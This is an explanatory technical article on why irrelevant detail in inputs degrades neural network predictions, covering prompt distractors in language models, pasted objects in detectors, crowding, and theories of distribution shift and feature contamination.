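# Irrelevant detail and neural network predictions: why extra information can push an input outside the training distribution

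## Irrelevant detail and the training distribution

Neural networks, programs that learn numerical weights from examples, often make worse predictions when their input contains extra, irrelevant detail. Researchers have measured this effect in networks that label photographs and in language models, which predict how a text continues and are used in chatbots. The detail may be an object pasted into a picture or thousands of meaningless words placed before an exam question. A plausible explanation is that the added detail makes the input unlike anything in the training data, but other explanations fit some of the experiments better.

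Take the prompt "The capital of Germany is". A language model should continue it with "Berlin". With the sentence "Computers are useful." in front, the model's score for "Berlin" drops by 1.1, a measurement that Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues report in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026). Nothing in the added sentence bears on Germany or on capitals, and a person who knew the answer before would know it still. (The drop is not universal: in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, short unrelated sentences raised the right answer's score on average.)

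### What makes a detail irrelevant

Write x for the original input, d for the added detail and y for the answer. The detail is irrelevant, or non-diagnostic, when

p(y | x, d) = p(y | x)

for every possible answer y. Anyone who already has x learns nothing about y from d. When an experimenter adds such a detail on purpose, it is a distractor.

The x on both sides of the equation above matters because a feature can be useless alongside other features but useful without them, as John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) showed in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*. In their example, two features are exact opposites, so a learner can do without either one but not both. They call such features weakly relevant and reserve "irrelevant" for features that add nothing whatever other features are present. The equation is looser and also counts redundant detail as irrelevant. For example,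 the grass under a cow adds nothing once the cow is in plain view, though grass alone is a fair clue to cows.

An ideal reasoner loses nothing by receiving an irrelevant detail. Such a reasoner updates by conditionalisation, which means replacing p(y | x) with p(y | x, d) on learning d. If the two are equal, the best answer stays the best answer. A more general theorem covers detail whose relevance the reasoner doesn't know in advance. Let u(a, y) be the payoff from giving answer a when the truth is y. Then

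max over a of E[u(a, y) | x] ≤ E[ max over a of E[u(a, y) | x, d] | x ].

The reasoner answers before learning d on the left side and after learning d on the right, where the outer average covers every possible value of d. The right side can't be smaller, because the reasoner can always give the same answer whatever d is. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with separate proofs that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who conditionalises. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's 1967 argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

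The theorem concerns averages, so a single true fact can still mislead. It also assumes that processing information takes no computation, but a network can do only a limited amount of computation per word, and extra words may use some of it up. So when an irrelevant detail makes a prediction worse, either the network's probabilities were already wrong or the detail used computation the network needed.

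People also let irrelevant information change their judgements. In a 1975 experiment by Shanteau, participants judged which of two boxes a series of beads came from. One box was 70% white and the other 70% red. After two white beads, they put the chance of the mostly white box at 69.3% on average. The next four beads were two white and two red, which cancel out, so the correct probability stayed at about 84% (if the boxes start out equally likely), but the average judgement fell to 60.6%. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, after work by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) in which non-diagnostic facts about a person weakened the effect of diagnostic ones.

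Two explanations of dilution have counterparts in the debate about networks. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that the extra facts made the person less typical of the category that supported the prediction. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces part of the effect to a rule of everyday talk, that people mention things because they matter. A participant who follows that rule is being reasonable, even though the experimenter isn't following it.

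### How a million examples run out

The training distribution is the probability distribution that generated a model's training examples. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) writes it as P_tr(X, Y), writes the distribution the model meets in use as P_te(X, Y), and defines a distribution shift as any difference between the two. Irrelevant detail produces a shift in which p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes while p(y | x), the distribution of correct answers for a given input, stays the same. Mukhoti (2023) defines this kind of shift in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*.

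A single input is out of distribution when the training distribution would produce it very rarely or never. What counts depends on the model's training set, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), so the same photograph may be ordinary for one network and strange for another. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four meanings of the term and warn that progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all of them. For language models, even a rough boundary is hard to draw because the training text covers so much of the web, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. That text certainly includes sentences about computers and sentences about Germany, but it may not include a particular sentence about computers directly before a particular question about Germany.

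Such gaps open quickly as details are added. Suppose that each of several details appears in one training example in ten, independently of the others, and that there are a million examples. Any one detail then appears about 100,000 times, a given combination of three about 1,000 times (1,000,000 × 0.1³), and a given combination of six about once. For a given combination of ten, the expected number is 0.0001, so the chance that even one example contains it is roughly one in ten thousand, although each detail is common on its own. More data helps slowly, because each added detail requires ten times as many examples to keep the expected number the same. A combination of ten needs ten billion examples to appear once on average.

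Real details aren't independent, so ordinary combinations, such as a kettle and a spoon in a kitchen, are much more common than this arithmetic suggests, and odd ones, such as a kettle on a beach, are even rarer than it suggests.

John and colleagues in effect tested a small version of this problem. The label was the parity of five bits (whether an odd or even number of them were on), and each example also included five random bits unrelated to the label. The 100 training examples covered nearly all 32 settings of the five relevant bits, but less than a tenth of the 1,024 settings of all ten. A decision-tree learner that used all ten bits got 50% of the full set wrong, no better than guessing. After a search procedure discarded unhelpful features, the error was zero.

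### Why rarity is not enough

Networks handle most long sentences and crowded photographs well, even though nearly every one is a combination that no training set contained. The counting argument alone would therefore imply more failures than actually occur. If the network's output f(x, d) equals f(x) for every value of the irrelevant detail d, then d does no harm, however rare it is. The random bits hurt the decision tree because the tree branched on them.

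The distribution-shift explanation is that added detail does harm because it makes the input unlike the training data. For this to be true, the input must be very rare in the training distribution, and the network's output must depend on the detail. Detail cannot do any harm unless the output depends on it, but the input has to be rare only if distribution shift is the cause. A network could also depend on a familiar detail, for instance by copying a common word from the prompt into its answer.

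Training corrects the weights only on examples that occur in the training data. Where there are no examples, training does not correct the output. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 2 points of score, and each unfamiliar detail shifts the lead by 0.3 in the rival's favour. Six details reduce the lead to 0.2, and a seventh reverses it. If the shifts go in random directions, they partly cancel, and some wrong answers become right. Details that don't shift the lead have no effect on the answer, however many are added.

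Experiments on CLIP, a family of networks that match images with captions, give examples both of rarity with little harm and of rarity with a good deal. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, picked out test photographs whose objects had each occurred in training but never all together. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption about as often as it did for familiar combinations. What predicted success was how often each object had occurred individually. (Some of the "new" combinations may not have been new, since an object counted as present in a training image only if the caption mentioned it, and captions leave out a lot of background.)

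Qu and Xie (2025) got a less reassuring result in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They pasted a small picture of a second object into ordinary photographs and had CLIP name the main one. Accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for the least expected pairs of objects than for the most expected, where the measure of how expected a pair is corrects for how common each word is by itself. This task differs from image search in a way that probably matters. A search caption may describe several objects in the photograph, so the user wants the result to depend on each of them, whereas in the pasting test only the main object is relevant.

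### Spurious correlations and adversarial perturbations

One similar, better-known failure is a spurious correlation, in which a detail predicted the label in training but later stops doing so. If most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, grass was evidence for "cow", and a network that relies on it has learned something true about its training data. In symbols, p(y | d) differed from p(y) in training, even though p(y | x, d) = p(y | x) may hold whenever the cow is in plain view. An irrelevant sentence such as "Computers are useful", by contrast, presumably never helped predict a country's capital.

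Networks can come to depend on details that were never informative. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes core features, which predict the label in every setting, from background features, which do not. It proves that, for a simple class of networks, training can create dependence on background features that never correlated with the label.

An attacker finds an adversarial perturbation by using the network's outputs or internal gradients to search for a change, often one too small for a person to notice, that reverses the answer. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists near the input, but not that ordinary irrelevant detail does harm. The distinction is less clear when an experimenter tries several distractors and keeps the most damaging one. Kukreja and colleagues checked for this by also using random distractors, moderately damaging ones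 and a single fixed sentence. The internal pattern they were studying still appeared, but the size of the damage depended on how the distractor was chosen, which is a reason to check the selection method before comparing results in this field.

### Tokens, heads and logits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each one. A stack of layers updates these representations one layer at a time. Within a layer, units called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and computes a weighted sum of information from them. The heads work in parallel, each with its own weighting.

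After the last layer the model has a logit for every token that could come next. A logit is a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(logit of i) / sum over all j of exp(logit of j).

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Berlin" starts at 90% and its logit alone falls by 1.1, its odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and its probability becomes 75%. If the other tokens' logits fall too, its probability falls less.

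Attention heads use softmax to compute their weights, which sum to one, so any weight on an irrelevant token leaves less for the others. Suppose a head gives one useful token a score of 5 and every filler token a score of 0. The useful token gets 94% of the weight among ten filler tokens and 13% among a thousand. A single irrelevant token that resembles the useful one and also scores 5 takes as much weight as about 148 filler tokens. Real heads can learn larger gaps between scores, but this example shows why the amount of added text and its resemblance to the useful part need to be considered separately.

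### Four kinds of added detail

Neutral detail is either meaningless or about an unrelated subject, and it doesn't suggest a different answer. One example is the sentence "Computers are useful." Another is the random pseudo-words that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put in front of exam questions in *The Illusion of Robustness*. These changed the average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 by less than one point, but accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 4 to 12 points.

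On-topic detail shares the question's subject or form without containing the answer. It is called a hard distractor, and it usually does make questions harder. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as a distractor becomes more similar to the question, accuracy falls and the model's written reasoning gets longer. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) surrounded a target problem with other problems and varied how closely these resembled the target while keeping their number fixed. Closer resemblance lowered accuracy in arithmetic and especially in analogies, where each surrounding problem introduced a competing rule. It did not lower accuracy in chains of facts, where the names in the question identified the right chain. On-topic detail can also help. In the Berlin example, adding "The capital of France is Paris." raised the right answer's logit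 by 1.8, presumably because it demonstrates the task.

Conflicting detail gives a competing answer, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich." It is often relevant, since a reader unsure of the capital should give it some weight. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to retrieve a numeric code from among decoys. Decoys with a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100%, while decoys that repeated the true sentence with another number cut it to nearly zero. If only the number set the true sentence apart, an ideal reader would also have had to guess. With two such decoys, the model was right 5 times in 15, the same rate as picking at random among the three sentences.

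Mere length is the amount of added text, regardless of its content. In the same retrieval test, 100 of the less similar decoys hurt performance no more than 20 did. Gupta and colleagues found that arithmetic was fairly robust to moderate numbers of extra problems, but shuffling sentences across problems, which adds no words, cut accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%. Length is hard to study by itself because added words nearly always have some content. Meaningless filler comes closest to isolating length, but thousands of words of it are also far less typical of the training distribution than a paragraph about computers.

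## Object detectors and a pasted elephant

An object detector is a network that draws a box around each object in a picture, names the object and gives a confidence score. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested how a detector responds when a picture gains an object that doesn't belong there. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at many positions in a photograph of a living room, and ran the detector on each resulting picture. They call this object transplanting. Both photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and the detector had been trained on other COCO photographs.

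The detector made three kinds of error. It missed the elephant at many positions. At one position it detected the elephant but labelled it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and relabelled a chair as a couch. In the first two cases the living room is the irrelevant detail, since it has no bearing on whether the pasted object is an elephant. In the third, the irrelevant detail is the elephant, which has no bearing on what the other objects are.

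Nobody had to search for a specially harmful image, as an attacker would. Rosenfeld and colleagues also picked pairs of photographs at random and got similar errors from five detectors. In one pair, a keyboard landed on a photograph of hot dogs. The strongest detector found the keyboard, but labelled a partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. (The published pictures show positions that produced new labels, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens.)

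### How often other objects change

To measure the rate, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and moved a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels. At every position they paired the detector's boxes with its boxes for the untouched photograph, allowing a pair only if the two had the same label. They then computed

S = (total overlap of the paired boxes) / max(number of new boxes − 1, number of original boxes).

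The "− 1" keeps the detection of the pasted object from counting as a change. S is 1 if every original box is still there in exactly the same place, and a position is "affected" if S falls below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If one of four objects disappears and the others stay put, S is 0.75, so the position doesn't count as affected. (The caption of the results table describes the threshold differently, as the smallest overlap at which two boxes match. On that reading, one lost object might be enough.)

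| Share of positions affected, by threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All positions, ignoring labels | 6.6% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

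At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object disturbs the other detections at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% of the positions where it covers nothing. Only the 4.5% figure isolates the effect of irrelevant detail, because covering an object removes evidence about it. If a keyboard covers part of a hot dog, a person might misname what is left too. Together, the two figures imply that roughly four fifths or more of the affected positions involved some covering.

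Still, 4.5% is about one position in 22, and at those positions the pasted object's box doesn't touch the others. The 22.4% at the strictest threshold is less worrying, since a box that moves by a pixel or two can count as a change there.

### The cat and the zebra

To understand how an object can influence the label of something it doesn't touch, Rosenfeld and colleagues investigated one mistake in detail. YOLOv3, a fast detector of the time, had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". The label stayed "zebra" when they blacked out every pixel outside the cat's box, but became "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

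The cat's own pixels never changed, so the label depended on other pixels, some inside the box and some outside it. A rectangular box around a cat always includes some background. Pixels outside the box can also affect the label, because each feature that the network computes summarises a patch of the image that can extend well beyond the box. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this feature interference and suspect that it causes most of the errors they found. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos described it more broadly, saying that by the top of the network "you have everything connected to everything".

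The test used only one cat, and an image with a black or noisy surround is unlike any ordinary photograph, so the network may have answered "dog" because of the noise in particular. The test does show that the output depends on irrelevant pixels, as the distribution-shift explanation requires, but it doesn't show whether rarity is the cause.

### Seams, strange pairs and deleted boxes

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several other causes, and later work helps to judge some of them.

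Cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges that real photographs rarely contain, so the detector may be reacting to those edges. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested this by moving objects onto new backgrounds with five degrees of blending, from raw cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing with matched brightness. Blending changed how much performance dropped, but at every setting detectors missed more objects on backgrounds where that kind of object rarely appears. The edges can't explain this difference between backgrounds, because pasting creates them on every background.

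Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024) report weaker evidence for the same conclusion in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*. They pasted a small photograph at the edge of a larger one, covering a tenth of its area. For one CLIP network, the share of images with a correct label among its top five guesses fell by 1.4 percentage points when the two photographs had similar subjects and by 5.7 when they had very different ones. Both versions had a seam, so the seam alone doesn't explain the difference. However, similar photographs often show the same kind of object, so the network could label the pasted photograph instead of the larger one and still be counted as correct.

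Another possible cause is that the training photographs never showed the two objects together, since elephants are rarely found in living rooms. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this by copying objects to new positions within the same photograph, where every pair of categories was already present, and the errors continued. A detector labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television. Unseen pairings therefore can't be the whole cause. The errors could still occur because the images are unusual in some other way, since a photograph with two identical cows, one of them standing by the television, is also unusual.

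Pooling may explain why moving the elephant changes its label. Many networks shrink their internal grid of features by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and a shift of a few pixels can change which values they keep.

The last suggestion concerns non-maximum suppression, the step many detectors use to remove duplicates. These detectors propose a large number of overlapping boxes, keep the one with the highest score and delete those that overlap it too much. If the elephant hides part of object A, A's box may disappear. A box for object B that A's box had been suppressing can then survive, and may suppress a box for object C. Such a chain could reach the far side of the room, but something has to start it. When the elephant covers nothing, its own box shouldn't overlap any of the original boxes, so it can't suppress them. Some score must have changed first, most likely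 because of feature interference.

Some newer detectors don't need this step. *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, lists its removal as a main advantage of DETR, a detector built on a transformer. Yet its descendant, Deformable DETR, missed 90% more objects when Zlotnikov and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, so detectors can evidently miss objects even without a step that deletes duplicate boxes.

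### Crowding

If features from neighbouring objects mix, nearby clutter should do more harm than distant clutter. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) reports this pattern in tests of eight detectors, where inserting an object close to an existing one was especially likely to cause errors. People have a similar weakness called crowding. A letter at the edge of vision that is readable alone becomes unreadable when other letters are close by, even though nothing covers it.

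A year before the elephant study, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, looked for crowding in small image-recognition networks. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten even digits, each alone on an empty image, then tested them with one or two other characters, called flankers, beside the digit. The flankers were odd digits, printed letters or handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each digit was 120 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image, which the researchers shrank to 60 by 60 pixels before a standard network processed it. Shrinking left the digit only about four pixels wide, so blur may explain some of the crowding.

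Accuracy fell as flankers moved closer, and two flankers reduced it at least as much as one. Printed letters reduced it the most, although they look less like handwritten digits than the Omniglot characters do. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to bright pixels and edges, which activate the network's filters. About 40% of the pixels in the printed letters were white, compared with about 20% for the other two kinds of flanker.

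Rarity alone does not easily explain these results. The networks were trained without flankers at any distance, yet close flankers hurt their performance more than distant ones did.

A second experiment fits the distribution-shift explanation much better. Volokitin and colleagues trained networks on digits with a flanker 120 pixels away on each side. These networks recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones. But when the flankers were 240 pixels away, accuracy fell below that for isolated digits. Training had made the networks robust to one arrangement of clutter rather than to clutter in general, and there are too many possible arrangements to cover them all, as with the combinations of details in the previous section.

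The researchers also tried an "eccentricity-dependent" network, modelled on the retina. It receives 11 square crops around the centre of the image. The smallest is 60 pixels wide, each of the others is about 1.4 times as wide as the last, and the largest is the whole image. All are resized to 60 by 60 pixels, so only the centre keeps fine detail. After training only on isolated digits, this network could recognise a digit between flankers, and even one embedded in a photograph of a place, where the standard network failed.

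The design worked only when the digit was near the centre, and only without a normalisation step that gave all the crops equal weight. This is probably because a 120-pixel crop around a central digit leaves out the flankers, so part of the input has no distractors. The design therefore needs another system to point it at the digit.

### Detectors and classifiers in 2026

The networks in these experiments are long out of date, but newer ones still have much of the problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors, including YOLO26 and three built on transformers. They used 1,079 photographs that each contained one object, and gave each object 30 new backgrounds with no other detectable objects. Missed detections rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. False detections fell, so the detectors usually failed by reporting nothing rather than the wrong thing.

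They also checked whether a detector had produced any box roughly around the object, however low its confidence. On the 20% of backgrounds that least suited the object, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%. Where a box remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence needed to report an object would therefore recover only some of the misses.

The share of objects the detector drew a box around fell by 9.9% on the backgrounds that suited the object best, compared with 3.6% on backgrounds that suited it moderately well. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that in a very familiar setting the detector depends on details such as lighting, scale and position, which a pasted object may not match.

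Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, avoided pasting in their test scenes by having an image generator draw each scene whole. A scene contains a main object and up to five companions. To decide which companions are typical, they counted how often pairs of objects appear together in COCO's training photographs and computed

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / (−log p(a, b)).

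This measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is 1 for objects that always appear together, 0 for objects that appear together as often as expected by chance, and −1 for objects that never appear together. A toaster scores high with a microwave and low with a car. Comparing scenes with the same number of objects separates the effect of unusual pairings from the effect of the number of objects.

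| Score out of 100, from no companions to four | Typical companions | Atypical companions |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO (detector) | 90.8 → 85.5 | 87.9 → 77.3 |
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 94.9 → 90.9 | 95.0 → 87.2 |
| DINOv3 (classifier) | 91.3 → 88.6 | 92.0 → 48.0 |

For the two detectors, typical companions lowered scores about half as much as atypical ones, so much of the drop occurs in any crowded scene. For DINOv3, which lists the objects in a picture without drawing boxes, nearly all of the drop comes from atypical companions. These scores cover every object in the scene. In a separate test that counted only the main object, DINOv3 identified it in 98% of scenes where it was alone and in 67% of scenes where its companions never appear with it in COCO. People's accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%, so the generated objects were still recognisable.

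Scale has helped only partly. Larger versions of DINOv3 had smaller gaps between typical and atypical scenes, but OpenCLIP, which learned from about two billion captioned images, had a larger gap than the original CLIP, which learned from 400 million.

The best evidence for distribution shift comes from changing the training data. Gairola and colleagues retrained DINOv3 on photographs with randomly chosen objects pasted in, which made odd combinations common. Its score with four atypical companions rose from 48.0 to 91.4, so rarity caused most of that loss, or at least training on odd combinations was enough to remove it. On real photographs, the same training narrowed DINOv3's gap only from 5.5 points to 4.1, and Co-DINO's from 9.2 to 9.0. Real photographs with unusual combinations may also be harder for reasons that pasting wouldn't fix, such as smaller or partly hidden objects.

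## Why a network learns background detail it does not need

Gairola and colleagues removed most of DINOv3's difficulty with unusual combinations of objects by changing its training photographs, so the difficulty was related to what the network learned, or failed to learn, from the original ones. A toaster beside a car doesn't affect whether the car is a car, so it isn't obvious why training would leave a network sensitive to the toaster. Networks start with random weights, and gradient descent, the standard training method, changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. Sensitivity to a useless detail can remain from the random starting weights, or the training steps can create it.

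### Weights that keep their random values

A linear model gives the simplest illustration of the first possibility. (It is only an illustration, since real networks aren't linear.) Let the score be

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and the sign of s gives the answer. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. If a feature is absent from every training example, its value is always 0, so its weight never moves. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which this happens the frozen subspace. Weights there keep their initial values however long training runs.

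Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 1, and the frozen weights are random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each new detail of size 1 adds its own weight to the score, so n details shift the score by an amount with standard deviation 0.1 × √n. With 25 new details, that standard deviation is 0.5 and about 2% of answers flip, while with 100 it is 1 and about 16% flip. A single detail would almost never flip an answer alone, because its weight would have to be ten standard deviations from zero.

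Training can also leave some combinations of weights unchanged, even for familiar features. If toasters and microwaves always appear together in training, their weights receive identical updates, so training determines the sum of the two weights but leaves their difference at its random starting value. A toaster without a microwave then shifts the score by an amount that training has only partly determined. Similarly, *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* shows that the weight on an input that never varies, such as a feature that is always present, gets the same gradient as the bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its sum.

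That 2023 proof applies to linear networks. If training such a network has to raise every score by 1, the bias and a feature present in every training input each supply half of the increase. Removing the feature then lowers the score by 0.5, even though the feature never distinguished one answer from another.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so the weights for absent features, which receive no other updates, shrink towards zero. With a factor of 0.9999, they fall to 37% of their starting size after 10,000 steps, and the 100 new details flip about 0.3% of answers instead of 16%. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports the same kind of benefit from a method that keeps the weights as small as possible. With this method, the final test error no longer depended on the size of the initial weights.

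In language models, tokens that training has hardly shaped are a rough counterpart to untrained weights. *MUTANT* (2025) describes models whose vocabulary included a few dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text. It averages the vectors of these tokens and treats real tokens with similar vectors as potential "glitch" tokens, meaning ones that training has hardly shaped. But "Computers are useful." contains only common tokens, and an elephant consists of edges and textures that a detector has processed many times, so leftover random weights can't be the main reason why such familiar material does harm.

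### Correlations that arise by chance

A familiar detail can be independent of the label and still look informative, because no finite sample is perfectly balanced. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) measures this accidental association by averaging y times the background over the n training examples, where the label y is +1 or −1 and the background is d independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. This average is a vector of typical length σ√(d/n). With 100 background numbers, that length equals σ for 100 examples and falls to 1% of σ for a million.

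Chance associations of this kind probably misled the decision tree that learned from random bits. In *How Spurious Features are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) prove for two simplified kinds of network that memorisation of features uncorrelated with the task weakens as the model generalises better. More data should therefore help a good deal.

### Neurons that fire for one class

More data would not help with feature contamination, the effect Zhang and colleagues named their paper after. Their network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The second layer adds up the results, counting some neurons towards class +1 and the others towards class −1.

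Every example follows the formula

x = Σ (core j) y zⱼ mⱼ + Σ zⱼ mⱼ

in which y is the label, each mⱼ is the direction of one feature, and each zⱼ is a random strength between 0 and 1. The directions are at right angles to one another, so no feature is mixed with any other in the input. A core feature changes sign with the label, which makes the label perfectly predictable. A background feature is positive for both classes and independent of the label. At test time the core features behave as before, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0. A network that ignored the background would do equally well on both sets.

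When a neuron that counts in favour of class +1 fires on an example the network doesn't yet classify confidently, gradient descent adds a small multiple of the label y times the input x to the neuron's weights. If the neuron doesn't fire, only weight decay changes its weights.

For a core feature, y times yz is z, so examples from both classes push the weight up. For a background feature, examples from class +1 push the weight up by z and examples from class −1 push it down by z. At first the neuron fires about equally often for both classes, so the background pushes cancel. As the core weights grow, the neuron fires more for class +1 and less for class −1, so downward pushes on the background weights become rare while upward pushes continue.

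If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of each class on which the neuron fires, and μ is a feature's average strength, the pushes are roughly

core: (p₊ + p₋)μ, background: (p₊ − p₋)μ.

This simplification treats firing as independent of any one feature's strength. A neuron that fires on 90% of one class and 20% of the other gets a push of 1.1μ on core features and 0.7μ on background features. Once it fires on all of one class and none of the other, the two pushes are equal. Zhang and colleagues prove that a substantial share of neurons ends up close to that state.

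In a linear network, no unit switches off, so both classes contribute in full at every step. Their effects on the background weights cancel throughout training, so those weights stay near their small random starting values.

Training adds weight to background detail because the detail has some use to a neuron that already fires for only one class. Background values are always positive in training, so a positive weight on them makes the neuron's output larger when it fires, which usually raises the score of the correct class. The background acts much like a bias, which the network in the theorem lacks. But Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with biases in both layers, and weight still accumulated on the background, both with ReLU and with three other activation functions.

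The theorem also allows for mild weight decay. Decay removes an untrained weight because no gradient updates counteract it, but it only limits the size of a contaminated weight, because training keeps pushing that weight away from zero.

### A neuron that falls silent

Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on a core feature and weight 0.6 on each of three background features, and the core feature has the value 0.8. If the background values are all +0.5, as they might be in training, the sum is

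0.8 + 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.7.

If they are all −0.5, the sum is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and ReLU turns it into 0. The core feature is as strong as before, but the neuron no longer transmits its signal.

A second neuron, for the other class, has weight −1 on the core feature and the same background weights. With the training background it outputs −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1, so the correct class leads by 1.6. With the shifted background both neurons output 0 and the lead disappears. Two linear neurons with the same weights would output −0.1 and −1.7 on the shifted background, so the lead would still be 1.6. The non-linearity therefore lets the background weights build up and also lets the shifted background erase the core feature's effect on the output.

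The example also shows a limit of the theory. If the three background values rise from 0.5 to 1, the neurons output 2.6 and 1.0, and the lead is again 1.6. Reversing the familiar background does harm, but strengthening it doesn't change the lead in this matched pair. The theorem likewise changes the values of background features already present in training without adding new ones, so it doesn't directly describe an elephant in a living room or an extra sentence in a prompt.

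The result is strong under its own assumptions, with training loss approaching zero while loss on the shifted examples stays roughly constant. But those assumptions include two classes, two layers with the second fixed, and a shift that changes the sign of every background feature at once. Theory has not moved far beyond such networks since. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), which studies how networks learn spurious correlations, is also limited to two layers and describes an extension to three as nontrivial.

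### Why this is not a spurious correlation

In a linear model, the push on a feature is the average of y times z, where y is the label (+1 for a cow, −1 otherwise) and z is the feature (1 if there is grass, 0 if not). If grass appears in 90% of cow photographs and 10% of an equal number of other photographs, that average is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the model learns to rely on grass. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why models rely on such features even in easy tasks where the core features would be enough. They traced this to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the training data.

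If grass appears equally often with and without cows, its average push on the weights is zero, and a linear model does not learn to use it. A ReLU neuron averages only over the examples on which it fires, and that average can be well above zero even in perfectly balanced data. Balancing the backgrounds across labels therefore removes a spurious correlation but not contamination. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, contamination would shrink if background values in training were as often negative as positive, because the pushes would then average out even for a neuron that fires for one class. Training on inputs with varied distractors might work partly for this reason.

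### Students that copy CLIP

Zhang and colleagues came to their theory through a distillation experiment, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output. The teachers were versions of CLIP. Each student had the same design as its teacher but started with random weights. It learned to match the teacher's representations of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The researchers then froze both networks, trained a linear classifier on each, and tested them on ImageNet and on five collections of less typical images.

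After allowing for differences in ordinary accuracy, the students closed about half of the robustness gap between ordinary ImageNet models and CLIP. They should have been about as robust as their teachers if robustness required only a good target to learn from. The table gives separate averages for the three collections of photographs and the two collections of sketches, paintings and other renditions.

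| Accuracy, teacher → student | ImageNet | Unusual photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% → 69.9% | 38.0% → 33.0% | 41.5% → 29.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% → 72.3% | 42.8% → 36.0% | 48.9% → 34.0% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.2% → 76.3% | 50.1% → 42.9% | 53.5% → 39.2% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% → 79.7% | 60.3% → 51.1% | 61.1% → 44.0% |

These four students matched their teachers on ImageNet, so the copying had worked there. (It worked less well elsewhere. A fifth student, built on a transformer, was nearly six points behind on ImageNet, and a student trained on wildlife photographs did much worse than its teacher even on familiar cameras. Those cases say little about robustness.)

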